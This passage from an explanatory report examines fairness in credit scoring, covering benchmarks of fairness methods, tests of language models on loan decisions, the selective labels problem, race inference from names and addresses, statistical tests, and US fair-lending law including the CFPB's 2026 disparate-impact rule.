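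To correct for this, Cruz and Hardt take a model trained to be fair and choose new group cutoffs that maximize accuracy and ignore fairness. This shows how accurate the model's score is. They then select the most accurate score of all and post-process it with different tolerances.

The researchers trained 11,000 models, most of them on American census data, to predict outcomes such as income, employment and health insurance. In every test, setting a separate cutoff for each group on the most accurate score matched or beat all the other methods at every level of fairness. One popular training-time method took about ten times as long to train as an ordinary model. Training for fairness still had some use, since on three of the five census tasks the most accurate score came from a model that used a fairness method.

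None of the tasks involved credit, and success was measured by accuracy, not profit. The census data sets each covered at least 600,000 people. The results are a good reason not to dismiss post-processing because of one benchmark, but they do not show what it would cost a lender with a few hundred young borrowers.

### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Newer benchmarks rarely measure profit, so they do not show whether separation has become cheaper or more expensive for lenders, although several use real loan data or examine methods for achieving separation.

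*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) applied Fairlearn's version of group cutoffs to eight tasks, two of them in lending. One used loans from Lending Club, an American online lender, and compared borrowers in different income bands. The other used government-backed farm loans and compared types of business. The table shows the larger of the two gaps in error rates, in percentage points.

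| Loans and model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Lending Club, logistic regression | 3.8 | 4.7 |
| Lending Club, gradient boosting | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| Farm loans, logistic regression | 0.5 | 4.7 |
| Farm loans, gradient boosting | 7.3 | 17.7 |

The method barely changed the results for Lending Club and worsened them for the farm loans. The gaps in error rates were small to begin with, so there was little to gain. In two other tasks, some of the failures disappeared when Narla chose the cutoffs on data not used to train the model, a step missing from most of the study. It makes sense for lenders to measure the gap before using the method and to check the result on new data.

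Narla also shows an undesirable way to reach equality. When the software had to equalize the rate of predicted defaults across income bands, which amounts to independence, one Lending Club model went from predicting default for under 4% of borrowers to about 40% in every band, although only 20% defaulted. A lender following these predictions would refuse far more people in every band. But the software had also switched to a definition of accuracy that gives defaulters and repayers equal weight, so the fairness rule may not have caused the increase.

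*Where to Intervene?* (2026) compares ways to narrow gaps between groups, using artificial records designed to protect the privacy of the people in the original data. Post-processing reduced group differences the most for a given level of performance, and did so more reliably than changes to the data or the training. Reject option classification was the most consistent method, as it was for Kozodoi and colleagues. The equalized odds method was also stable, which it was not in their results.

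*Algorithmic Tradeoffs in Fair Lending* (2025), the only recent study here that measures costs in money, is a simulation. It assumes a 10% interest rate and a 70% loss on each default, so the lender needs 87.5% of borrowers to repay to break even. Every model lost money, with or without a fairness rule, so a percentage cost like those above would be meaningless. Independence generally cost more than equal opportunity, as in the FICO study. Leaving group membership out of the model reduced the loss from $180,000 to $154,000 and narrowed the gaps between groups.

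### Loan decisions by language models

Researchers have also begun to test large language models for credit decisions. So far, these models seem a poor way to reduce gaps in error rates. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) compares them with conventional models on six prediction tasks, using eight fairness methods for each kind. On average, two measures of the error gap were 52% and 60% lower for the conventional models, which were also 11% more accurate. These averages include tasks outside lending, such as predicting reoffending from the COMPAS records.

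Most tests on loan applications check whether the model changes its decision when only the applicant's apparent race changes, rather than comparing error rates across groups. The results conflict. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), Google's Gemma 3 approved 27.27% of applications with typically white names and 27.13% of the same applications with typically Black names. Its decision differed in 22 of 1,500 pairs, 12 in favour of the white name and 10 in favour of the Black name. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) reports that several open-source models made systematically different recommendations for applicants who differed only in a racial indicator. *FinTrust* (2025), a benchmark for financial uses of language models, checks whether default predictions on the German data stay the same when age, gender or race changes.

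A model can pass a test that changes only the applicant's name and still violate separation. If it judges applicants only by income, changing the name will make no difference, but repayers in a poorer group will be refused more often than repayers in a richer one. A model could also satisfy separation overall and treat some pairs of identical applicants differently. These tests do not record who repaid, so they cannot show whether a language model's error rates are equal or what it would cost to equalize them.

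## Whether lenders can measure their error rates

A lender finds out whether applicants repay only if it approves them. Separation compares error rates among everyone who applied, so the lender cannot calculate those rates from its loan records alone. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because past decisions select which people have a recorded outcome, or label.

If a lender tested its current decisions on its current borrowers, both rates would be 100% in every group, because it approved all of them. Lenders usually test a new model on people whom an older policy approved. That test is more informative, but it can be less accurate for one group than for another.

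### A gap that loan records hide

Suppose again that 900 applicants in group A and 700 in group B would repay. Under its old policy, the lender approved 720 of these applicants in group A but only 350 in group B. It is now testing a new model.

| Applicants who would repay | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved by the old policy | 720 | 350 |
| Of these, approved by the new model | 648 (90%) | 315 (90%) |
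| Refused by the old policy | 180 | 350 |
| Of these, approved by the new model | 72 (40%) | 140 (40%) |
| All repayers approved by the new model | 720 of 900 (80%) | 455 of 700 (65%) |

The lender has outcomes only for the people in the top two rows, so it concludes that the true positive rate is 90% in both groups. Among all applicants, the rate is 80% in group A and 65% in group B. The new model is less likely to approve repayers whom the old policy refused, and group B has far more of them. The lender's estimate of the false positive rate can be wrong for the same reason.

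Kallus and Zhou (2018) call such a gap "residual unfairness" in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*. They study what happens when a lender uses Hardt and colleagues' method to equalize true positive rates among past borrowers. In this example, the rate among all applicants is lower than the rate among past borrowers by 10 points for group A and 25 points for group B, which leaves a 15-point gap between the groups. They prove that if the old policy approved one group's repayers at lower scores than the other's, the corrected model will still favour that group.

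A simulation of 100,000 loan applicants illustrates this. One group tends to have more bank accounts and the other more late payments, and the old policy favoured applicants with better files. Equalizing the groups' true positive rates among past borrowers at any level between 58% and 95% left the second group worse off among all applicants.

Whether the correction works depends on how the old policy chose whom to refuse. If it had refused half of group B by lottery, the other half would still be representative and the correction would work. Kallus and Zhou removed the tenth of cardholders with the lowest incomes from credit card data and found that a correction based on the rest would tend to disadvantage younger people. When they instead removed the tenth with the lowest income per dependent, the correction would tend to disadvantage older people.

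Their largest real example concerns police stops in New York City. They trained a model on records of past stops to decide whom to search for weapons, and adjusted it so that it would target 11% of innocent people in each racial group. When they reweighted the records to match the city's population, the rate was still 11% for white people but 14% for Black people and 20% for white Hispanic people. These figures assume that the people whom the police stopped resemble other residents of the same precinct and racial group, which is doubtful because officers choose whom to stop.

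### Estimating the outcomes of refused applicants

One remedy is to give more weight to borrowers who resemble the people the lender refused. Suppose that applicants in group B whom the new model would refuse had one chance in seven of approval under the old policy. The lender has 35 repaid loans from such applicants and counts each as seven, which makes 245. Those it would approve had nine chances in 13, so each of their 315 repaid loans counts as 13/9, which makes 455. The estimated true positive rate is 455 out of 700, or 65%, which is correct.

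A lender can use approved applicants to estimate how refused applicants would have repaid only if those with the same recorded information repay at the same rate. This assumption fails if loan officers based decisions on signs of risk that they noticed in interviews but left out of the file. Kallus and Zhou add that it can fail when applicants take a loan elsewhere, if those more likely to repay have more offers to choose from. Every kind of applicant must also have had some chance of approval. If the old policy refused everyone with a score below 620, the lender has no comparable borrowers from whom to estimate their repayment rate.

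Lenders can also fit a model to their borrowers and use it to predict what refused applicants would have done, a practice known as reject inference. The estimated true positive rate is then

sum of repayment probabilities for approved applicants / sum for all applicants

In group J from the earlier example, the lender approves 500 people with a 90% chance of repaying and refuses 500 with a 60% chance. The estimated share of repayers who were approved is therefore 450/750, or 60%. Unlike reweighting, this method can produce estimates for people below a strict cutoff, but it assumes that the pattern above the cutoff continues below it.

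In *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021) tested reject inference on 7,414 personal loan applications to the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. Of these applications, 44.9% led to a loan, and 2% of the loans defaulted within five months. They looked for models that were about as accurate as an ordinary one but had a smaller difference in average predicted risk between applicants from disadvantaged regions and other applicants.

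Since nobody knows whether refused applicants would have repaid, Coston and colleagues simulated approvals and defaults from patterns in part of the data. They then hid the outcomes of applicants the simulated bank refused. Models that used estimated outcomes for these applicants were more accurate than any model trained only on funded loans, and only one of the models trained on funded loans alone had a smaller regional difference. For every method, the difference looked smaller among funded applicants than it was among all applicants.

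The experiment shows that selective labels can mislead an auditor about the size of a disparity, but it is weaker evidence that the remedy works in a real bank. In the simulation, approval and default depended only on the recorded data, so the method's main assumption was true by design. Coston and colleagues also compared average predictions rather than error rates, so their results do not show how well a lender could measure separation.

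Repayment of other debts can stand in for some of the missing outcomes. In *How Costly is Noise?* (2021), Blattner and Nelson checked whether people who failed to get a mortgage fell at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity loan within 24 months of applying. More than 90% of applicants had some other credit product on file. Among people who did get a mortgage, default on other debts was closely related to default on the mortgage. The method assumes the same relationship holds for people who didn't get one, although they may find it easier to pay a credit card bill because they have no mortgage payments.

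### Random approvals

A lender could avoid most of these assumptions by approving a random sample of the people it would normally refuse, as the South African lender in Karlan and Zinman's study did with applicants it had narrowly rejected. To measure error rates for the whole group, the lender must draw the sample from all refused applicants, because those who were narrowly rejected reveal little about people with much lower scores.

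Approving refused applicants at random can be expensive. In the running example, the lender refuses 380 people in group B, of whom 140 would repay. If it approved 38 of them at random, about 14 would repay and 24 would default. The lender gains $18 on each good loan and loses $82 on each bad one, so the experiment would cost $1,716, a third of its profit on the group. It would also give 24 people loans they could not repay.

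The estimate would still be rough. If 14 of 38 people repay, the true share among all 380 could plausibly be from 22% to 52%. The lender's true positive rate for group B would then be between 74% and 87%.

### Lenders and officers of differing strictness

Differences between decision-makers can provide similar evidence without an experiment. Suppose two loan officers each see 100 similar applicants from the same group. The strict officer approves 50, of whom two default, and the lenient officer approves 70, of whom eight default. If the lenient officer approves everyone the strict one would, six of the 20 additional borrowers default. This suggests that 14 of the 50 applicants the strict officer refused would have repaid.

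The comparison requires the two sets of applicants to be alike, which is a reasonable assumption if the lender assigns applicants to officers at random. It also requires the officers to rank applicants in the same order. If the lenient officer refuses some people whom the strict one would approve, the difference between their results no longer describes a particular set of 20 applicants.

Blattner and Nelson use changes in banks' strictness over time to estimate default rates among marginal borrowers. Under the Community Reinvestment Act, American regulators regularly examine whether banks serve their local communities, including poorer areas. Banks tend to lend more in those areas shortly before an examination. If a bank makes ten extra loans and has three extra defaults, the default rate among these marginal borrowers is 30%. For refinanced mortgages, Blattner and Nelson estimate marginal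 default rates of 6.9% for minority borrowers and 6.3% for others. The method assumes that an examination affects lending only by making the bank more lenient, and never leads it to refuse someone it would otherwise have approved.

### Bounds on the error rates

Neither officer has repayment records for the 30 applicants whom even the lenient one refused. If none of them would repay, the strict officer approves 48 of the group's 62 repayers, or 77%. If all 30 would repay, the strict officer approves 48 of 92, or 52%. The strict officer's true positive rate must lie between these bounds. Without the lenient officer's results, it could be anywhere from 49% to 100%.

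Bounds require no assumption about applicants whom no lender approved, but they may be too wide to show whether a lender satisfies separation. Using only its own loan records, the lender in the running example could put its true positive rate between 73% and 100% for group A and between 60% and 100% for group B. The rates could be equal, or either group's could be much higher. A narrower range requires more evidence or an assumption, such as a limit on how many refused applicants would repay.

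### Errors in the record of who repaid

Even if a lender had a recorded outcome for every applicant, misleading records would distort its measured error rates. The Australian data count only defaults within five months, so a borrower who stops paying in the sixth month counts as a repayer. If members of one group tend to get into difficulty later than members of another, the short period makes the first group look safer by comparison.

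Lenders may also record the same behaviour differently across groups. Blattner and Nelson cite research showing that low-income borrowers and borrowers in areas with more minority residents were more likely to receive forbearance, an agreement to pause or reduce payments. Some of the financial trouble in these groups may therefore never appear as a default.

Credit records also miss debts to relatives and to lenders that do not report to the main credit bureaus. Reliably repaying such a debt does not improve a person's record, and someone who defaults on one may still look like a good payer. Blattner and Nelson tested whether these gaps help explain the difference in predictive accuracy between groups by adding payday loan records to their models, but the difference did not shrink. Other research they cite found that people who apply for payday loans are often behind on their ordinary debts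 too, so the main bureaus may already have much of the same information. The test provides little evidence about loans between relatives, which leave no such record.

An accurate record can still mislead if the loan's terms caused the default. In the earlier example, 100 of group B's 300 defaulters fail to repay only because the lender charges their group more. The lender approves 20 of these 100 people, along with 560 of the 700 who repay even at the higher price. On equal terms, the group would have 800 repayers, and the same decisions would give a true positive rate of 580/800, or 72.5%. The test based on recorded outcomes gives 80%, the same as for group A, because it counts the other 80 people as correct refusals, although the lender should have approved them on fair terms.

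### Noisier scores for minority and low-income applicants

Credit scores are also less informative for some groups. Blattner and Nelson studied VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, using TransUnion's records of 50 million people. Among mortgage applicants, the area under the ROC curve was 7% smaller for minority applicants than for others, and 9% smaller for the poorest quarter than for everyone else. At a given false positive rate, a lender relying on the score will usually approve a smaller share of repayers in groups where the score is less accurate.

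A model that mainly reflects how the majority behaves could cause the accuracy gap between groups. To test this, Blattner and Nelson trained their own models on 364,979 applicants. Using a separate model for each group or giving the groups equal weight in training made almost no difference to the gap.

The data were a more important cause. The score was less accurate for credit files with few accounts, a short history, a past default or only one type of loan. The area under the curve was 0.72 for files with one or two accounts and 0.85 for files with 10 to 14. Files of these less accurately scored kinds were more common among minority and low-income applicants, and this difference accounted for about half of the accuracy gap. Most of the rest was among people with no past defaults, whose first default may be harder to predict if their incomes are less stable.

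Blattner and Nelson then used a model of the mortgage market to estimate how approvals would change if scores were equally precise for all groups. About 35% of minority applicants got a mortgage, compared with more than 50% of others. Equal precision would raise the minority approval rate by eight percentage points and close about half the gap. For low-income applicants, it would narrow the gap by only 0.8 points, partly because more precise scores would also lead lenders to reject some applicants who were too risky.

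The estimates hold each group's underlying default risk fixed and assume that lenders compete until they make no profit and that risks and score errors follow a normal distribution. The evidence is weaker for low-income applicants, because bank examinations had a less clear effect on lending to them. Even so, the result for minority applicants suggests that poor information causes a large part of their lower approval rate. Poor information may also perpetuate itself, since a person who cannot get credit has little chance to build a credit file that would make their score more accurate.

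### Inferring race from names and addresses

Blattner and Nelson's data did not include people's race, so they inferred it from names and addresses. Many lenders and regulators have to do the same, because American law generally bars lenders from asking applicants their race, except for mortgages. A common method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which uses census data to combine the racial make-up of people with a given surname with that of a neighbourhood.

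Suppose 40% of people with the applicant's surname are Black and 60% are white, and a Black person is three times as likely as a white person to live in the applicant's neighbourhood. The method multiplies 0.4 by 3 and 0.6 by 1, giving 1.2 and 0.6. The applicant's estimated probability of being Black is therefore 1.2 out of 1.8, or 67%. This assumes that surname and neighbourhood are unrelated among people of the same race.

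An auditor can assign each applicant to their most likely race, often leaving out those whose highest probability is below some threshold. Or the auditor can count an applicant who is 67% likely to be Black and 33% likely to be white as 0.67 of a Black applicant and 0.33 of a white applicant when calculating approval rates. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) shows that both methods can give the wrong gap in approval rates between groups.

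In their example, a richer neighbourhood has 70 people from an advantaged group and 30 from a disadvantaged one, and a poorer neighbourhood has the reverse. If the lender approves everyone in the richer neighbourhood and nobody in the poorer one, the approval rates are 70% for the advantaged group and 30% for the disadvantaged group. An auditor who infers race from neighbourhood alone would assign everyone in the richer neighbourhood to the advantaged group and everyone else to the disadvantaged group. The auditor would then measure a gap of 100 percentage points instead of 40.

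The table compares the two methods under three lending policies. Chen and colleagues devised the first two policies, and the third is the second with the two groups' approval rates swapped.

| Approval rates, advantaged / disadvantaged group | True gap | Each person assigned to one race | Each person divided by probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richer area 100% / 100%, poorer area 0% / 0% | 40 points | 100 points | 40 points |
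| Richer area 70% / 80%, poorer area 20% / 30% | 10 points | 46 points | 18 points |
| Richer area 80% / 70%, poorer area 30% / 20% | 30 points | 54 points | 22 points |

Dividing people by probability gives the right answer only when race makes no difference to approval among neighbours. In the bottom row, the lender favours the advantaged group within each neighbourhood, so the method misses part of the gap. This is a serious weakness because an auditor would especially want to detect this kind of unequal treatment.

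In real mortgage data, Chen and colleagues found that assigning each person to a single race usually exaggerated the gap, and the size of the error depended heavily on the threshold used. Counting each person partly toward each race, in proportion to the probabilities, tended to understate the gap. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) cites a similar result for small-business loans on Lendio, an online marketplace. The measured approval gap was 1.4 percentage points with BISG probabilities and 2.3 points when researchers inferred race from images.

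*Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) cites two studies which argue that an accurate proxy for race can still give an inaccurate estimate of the disparity. The estimate's accuracy depends on whether the proxy's mistakes are related to the lender's decisions. According to *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019), proxies alone generally cannot determine the exact disparity.

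Most of this research concerns approval rates, but mistakes about race also affect measured error rates. Suppose two groups have equal numbers of repayers, and the lender approves 80% of the repayers in one group and 60% in the other. If an auditor misclassifies the race of a random tenth of each group, the measured rates will be 78% and 62%, and the gap will shrink from 20 points to 16. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) sets out conditions under which using inferred race in a regression always reduces the estimated differences between groups. An auditor who also has to estimate who would have repaid may make two errors, which could offset or reinforce each other.

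### Testing whether a gap is due to chance

Even with perfect records, a gap can appear in a sample by chance. Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin (2022) propose a formal test in *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models*. For separation, it uses one table of approvals and refusals by group for repayers and another for defaulters. The test compares the number of people in each cell with the number expected if both groups had the same rate, and adds up

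(observed − expected)² / expected

over all eight cells. If separation holds, the total will exceed 5.99 in only about 5% of large samples.

Suppose an auditor samples 90 repayers and 10 defaulters from group A, and 70 repayers and 30 defaulters from group B. The lender approved 72 of the repayers and 2 of the defaulters in group A, and 49 of the repayers and 9 of the defaulters in group B. The true positive rate is therefore 80% for A and 70% for B, and the false positive rate is 20% for A and 30% for B. The chi-squared statistics for the two gaps add up to about 2.5, so the gaps could easily be due to chance. With ten times as many people and the same rates, the total would be about 25, which is strong evidence against separation. A small lender can pass this test because it has too little data to reveal a real gap.

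Hurlin and colleagues applied the test to the German credit data, in which 35% of the 310 women and 28% of the 690 men defaulted. Most models that used gender failed most of the tests, which covered separation and five other criteria. Most models that did not use gender passed. But when the researchers slightly changed the settings used to build a decision tree, the new tree failed almost every test, although it was nearly as accurate (79% of its predictions were correct, against 81.5% for the old tree).

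Hurlin and colleagues look for the variables behind such a failure by giving every applicant the same value for one variable, leaving the model otherwise unchanged, and repeating the test. If the model now passes, that variable contributes to the disparity. In the decision tree, this happened with six variables: loan length, loan purpose, credit history, savings, bank account status, and whether the applicant had a telephone.

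The telephone variable was only weakly related to gender or default. But when the model treated everyone as having no telephone, it passed all the tests, and the area under the ROC curve fell only from 0.839 to 0.833. Removing a variable and retraining the model was less reliable, because the new model could use other variables related to the removed one. Removing account status reduced the area to 0.673.

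The German results illustrate the method more than they provide evidence about lending. Hurlin and colleagues tested the models on the same loans they had used to build them, and the usual version of the data contains the errors noted earlier.

A second application used data on 30,000 credit card clients in Taiwan and was more rigorous, because the researchers tested the models on 8,575 clients left out of the training data. Most models passed, but one, built with a method called XGBoost, failed the tests for equal opportunity and independence. Giving everyone the same value for a previous payment corrected the problem and reduced the area under the curve only from 0.770 to 0.767. However, the researchers chose this value using the same clients on whom they tested the corrected model, so the model might do worse on new clients.

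Both data sets include only people who had already received credit. The test accounts for chance differences among those people, but a lender could pass it and still have unequal error rates among all its applicants, as in the example of the 720 and 350 past borrowers.

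## What credit law requires and permits

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), the main American law against discrimination in lending, does not mention error rates. Until 2026, federal regulators accepted that statistical gaps between groups could help prove a violation, and such evidence still matters for mortgages and under some state laws. Setting a separate cutoff for each group is the most direct way to equalize error rates, but it would probably be illegal if the groups were defined by race or sex.

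### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Congress passed ECOA in 1974 to ban credit discrimination based on sex or marital status. In 1976 it added race, color, religion, national origin, age and the other characteristics listed in Regulation B, the rule that implements the Act.

American lawyers distinguish two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, for example by requiring a higher score from women. Disparate impact means applying the same policy to everyone when the policy disproportionately harms one group and the lender has no good business reason for it. It does not require intent to discriminate. The doctrine comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 employment case in which the Supreme Court ruled against a company whose diploma and test requirements excluded far more Black workers than white ones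 and had no proven connection to job performance.

Kumar, Hines and Dickerson (2022), in *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms*, describe how a disparate-impact case proceeds:

1. The plaintiff identifies a specific policy and shows that it disproportionately harms a protected group.
2. The lender can reply that the policy serves a legitimate business need.
3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the lender refused to use a less discriminatory alternative.

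The Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA allows such claims. Federal regulators took the view that it does from 1977 until 2026.

### Why approval rates come first

The first stage concerns who gets credit, so the natural evidence is each group's approval rate, which is also easier to calculate than error rates. In employment cases, courts look at the ratio between two groups' selection rates, and a common rule of thumb treats a ratio below 80% as a warning sign.

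The 80% rule can conflict with separation. In the running example, the lender approves 74% of group A and 62% of group B, a ratio of 84%, so it passes. With perfect foresight, the same lender would approve 90% of group A and 70% of group B. The ratio would then be 78%, and the lender would fail even though it refused no one who would repay. Its approval rates would still look suspicious at the first stage, although it would have an excellent defence at the second.

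Kumar and colleagues note that simply comparing approval rates is usually not enough in a credit case. Higher courts generally expect plaintiffs to compare *qualified* applicants. The CFPB has used a related method, which estimates how much group membership changes an applicant's chance of refusal when legitimate credit characteristics stay the same.

Kumar and colleagues think equal opportunity fits these precedents closely, because it compares approval rates among people who would repay. They also say the law focuses much more on qualified people who are refused than on unqualified people who are approved, which makes equal opportunity a better match than full separation.

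The match depends on what "qualified" means. A lender cannot know who will repay, so it would prefer to define qualified applicants by estimated risk. The definition determines the result for groups J and K, where the lender approves every safe applicant and refuses every risky one.

| Applicants compared | Approved in group J | Approved in group K |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 50% | 20% |
| People who would repay | 60% | 27% |
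| People with a 90% chance of repaying | 100% | 100% |

The first two comparisons suggest a serious disparity, but the third suggests none. A court that accepted the lender's risk estimates could find no discrimination even though the lender's decisions badly violate equal opportunity.

In practice, any of these comparisons has posed little legal risk to lenders that used ordinary credit scores. According to Kumar and colleagues, no disparate-impact challenge to credit scores had succeeded as of 2022. One reason is that regulators interpreted business need generously. Another is that lenders could credibly argue that scoring extends more credit to minority applicants than other methods do.

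### The legal risk of group cutoffs

ECOA prohibits lenders from using an applicant's protected characteristics in a credit decision. Kumar and colleagues therefore expect little use of fairness methods that need to know the applicant's group at the time of the decision. These methods include separate cutoffs, separate models for each group, and Hardt and colleagues' lottery.

In the earlier example of post-processing, an applicant with a score of 650 would be certain of a loan in group B but would have only a one in four chance in group A. If the groups were races, a rejected applicant from group A could point to a difference in treatment based on race alone, and the lender's wish to be fair to group B would be a weak defence.

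Age is a partial exception, because ECOA allows a scoring system to consider it if the system is "demonstrably and statistically sound". This might help a lender whose score predicts repayment better when it includes age. It is less clear that the exception would protect a cutoff chosen to equalize error rates, because such a cutoff can make the lender's decisions less accurate.

ECOA also has an exception for special purpose credit programs, which lend to people who would otherwise struggle to get credit. These programs could once limit eligibility to members of a particular race or sex, although few lenders did so. Under the 2026 rule, programs in which for-profit organizations take part may not use race, color, national origin or sex to limit eligibility, according to *12 CFR Part 1002*, the CFPB's official page on Regulation B.

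Methods that use group data only during training, such as fairness penalties, have a less certain legal status. Some scholars worry that courts could still treat them as disparate treatment or compare them to racial quotas. Kumar and colleagues cite the legal scholar Pauline Kim, who concludes that the law permits efforts to remove bias from a process, such as correcting biased data, but that courts are likely to closely scrutinize methods that resemble quotas. A penalty that narrows the gap between two groups' error rates partly resembles both kinds of method.

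### Choosing a less discriminatory model

The third stage of a disparate-impact case suggests a safer way to reduce gaps. A lender can build many models, using different data and settings, and look for one that predicts about as well as its current model but harms the disadvantaged group less. It uses group data only to compare the models. The model it selects applies the same rules and cutoff to every applicant.

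Such a search is feasible because many models can be about equally accurate and still make different decisions about individuals. Coston and colleagues used the same idea in their search among models for an Australian bank. Some researchers argue that searching is an obligation, as the title of *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) suggests.

But the lender has to decide what "less discriminatory" means. Suppose it has a current model and two alternatives for groups A and B, and the gains and losses on each loan are the same as before.

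| Model | Approval rate, A / B | Ratio of approval rates | True positive rate, A / B | False positive rate, A / B | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 74.0% / 52.0% | 70% | 80% / 70% | 20% / 10% | $17,680 |
| First alternative | 68.7% / 56.1% | 82% | 75% / 75% | 12% / 12% | $17,664 |
| Second alternative | 69.2% / 58.4% | 84% | 76% / 77% | 8% / 15% | $17,668 |

The three models are almost equally profitable. Only the first alternative satisfies separation, but the second has a higher ratio of approval rates. A lender preparing for a disparate-impact claim would have reason to choose the second, although its false positive rates differ by seven percentage points. The example raises the title question of *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024).

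A search can also fail to find a fair model. If a lender can only distinguish safe from risky applicants in groups J and K, a rule that ignores group membership can equalize the true positive rates only by giving safe and risky applicants the same chance of a loan. The lender would need better data, not another model trained on the same data.

Kumar and colleagues point out that lenders can sometimes change the gaps between groups just by moving the single cutoff for all applicants. They think such indirect adjustments may be easier to defend in court than directly forcing a model to meet a fairness criterion.

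### Limits on collecting race data

To compare models, the lender has to know which group past applicants belonged to. Regulation B generally prohibits lenders from asking about race, color, religion, national origin or sex. The rule is meant to keep lenders from using the information to discriminate, but it also makes discrimination harder to detect.

Mortgages are the main exception. Under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, which Congress passed in 1975 in response to redlining, many lenders must ask for applicants' race and sex and report the answers. The reports cover lending decisions but not whether borrowers later repaid, so outsiders cannot calculate error rates from them alone.

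Lenders may also collect protected information to test their own compliance with ECOA, provided they tell applicants that answering is voluntary. Kumar and colleagues report that lenders very rarely do this. They may fear that the data could support claims against them. For most other consumer loans, a lender that wants to compare races has to infer race from names and addresses, with the errors described earlier.

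The Federal Reserve, which was responsible for Regulation B at the time, considered lifting the ban several times. In 2003 it rejected a proposal to do so, partly out of concern that lenders might misuse the data. It also expected that many lenders would not collect the data and that the rest would use inconsistent methods, making the results impossible to compare. Consumer advocates and researchers found the concern about misuse unconvincing.

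A 2010 law requires lenders to collect data on applicants specifically for small-business lending. The CFPB published a rule on May 1, 2026, that changed which lenders and loans the requirement covers and what information lenders must collect, according to Congress.wiki's *Small Business Lending Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026).

### The federal rule of April 2026

On April 22, 2026, the CFPB published a rule, effective July 21, stating that ECOA does not authorize disparate-impact claims. The bureau adopted its proposal unchanged after receiving about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. An executive order of April 2025 had directed federal agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible.

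The CFPB's rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), relies mainly on the wording of ECOA, which makes it unlawful to discriminate "on the basis of" a protected characteristic. Other laws that allow disparate-impact claims refer to the effects of an action. The Fair Housing Act, for example, makes it illegal to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race. The Supreme Court treated that phrase as central when it held in *Inclusive Communities* (2015) that the housing law covers disparate impact. The bureau finds no similar phrase in ECOA.

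Regulators had previously relied on the record of congressional debates and reports. A 1976 Senate report stated that courts and agencies were "free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices" and cited *Griggs*. The bureau accepts that this is evidence of what Congress intended, but thinks it cannot make up for the missing words in the Act.

Critics have a good reply from the same 2015 decision, in which the Supreme Court held that another section of the Fair Housing Act, covering home loans, allows disparate-impact claims. Like ECOA, that section prohibits discrimination without any phrase about effects. The bureau answers that the Court gave little explanation, and that the section contains an exemption for property appraisers that would be pointless if the law covered only disparate treatment. ECOA has exemptions too, but the bureau argues that they protect lenders only from claims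 of disparate treatment. This is a real difference between the two laws, but the housing provision is still an awkward precedent for the bureau because it also concerns lending and its wording is very similar.

Critics also point out that ECOA requires courts to consider how far a violation was intentional when they set punitive damages. They infer that some violations must be unintentional. The bureau replies that the provision may distinguish only between degrees of intent. Two federal appeals courts have found that ECOA allows disparate-impact claims, and two have assumed so without deciding. The bureau gives these decisions little weight because the courts did not analyse the wording of the Act.

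The bureau worries that the threat of liability leads lenders to consider race when they design policies, or to avoid policies that would expand access to credit. Critics say the bureau gave no examples of lenders considering race in this way. They fear that discrimination by automated credit models will go unpunished because it is hard to prove that anyone intended it.

Some critics add that protecting one group need not disadvantage anyone else, because credit, unlike college admission, is not a competition for a fixed number of places. That may be true of a search for a better model, but some ways of equalizing error rates do disadvantage others. In the earlier example, 245 safe applicants in group J lost their loans under separation.

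Disparate treatment remains illegal under the new rule. Some of the rule's supporters told the bureau that disparate treatment includes deliberately using a proxy for race, and that statistical evidence could still help prove it. A gap in error rates could therefore prompt an investigation. The gap alone would be weak evidence of intent, because the lender to groups J and K has a large gap even though it treats applicants of equal risk alike.

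### Challenges to the rule

Courts do not have to accept the bureau's interpretation of ECOA, because the Supreme Court held in *Loper Bright* (2024) that courts must interpret statutes themselves, without deferring to the agencies that administer them. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* says it is unclear whether courts will agree with the bureau. A borrower could therefore still bring a disparate-impact claim and ask a court to reject the bureau's interpretation.

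On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations sued in federal court in Massachusetts to overturn the changes, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from one of the organizations representing them. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes this as the second lawsuit against the rule.

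In *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, Berry (2026) reported in August that the Federal Trade Commission has also stopped bringing disparate-impact claims. The FTC shares responsibility for enforcing ECOA and oversees many nonbank lenders. Enforcement therefore depends much more on private plaintiffs and the states.

### Mortgages and state law

Mortgage lenders must also comply with the Fair Housing Act, which the CFPB's rule does not change. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) has had its own disparate-impact rules since 2013. On January 14, 2026, it proposed to repeal them and leave the subject to the courts. The repeal was still a proposal on April 27, when Lehman (2026) explained in *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* that it would remove the department's official test for such claims. Repeal would not overturn the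 Supreme Court's 2015 decision, so plaintiffs could still sue.

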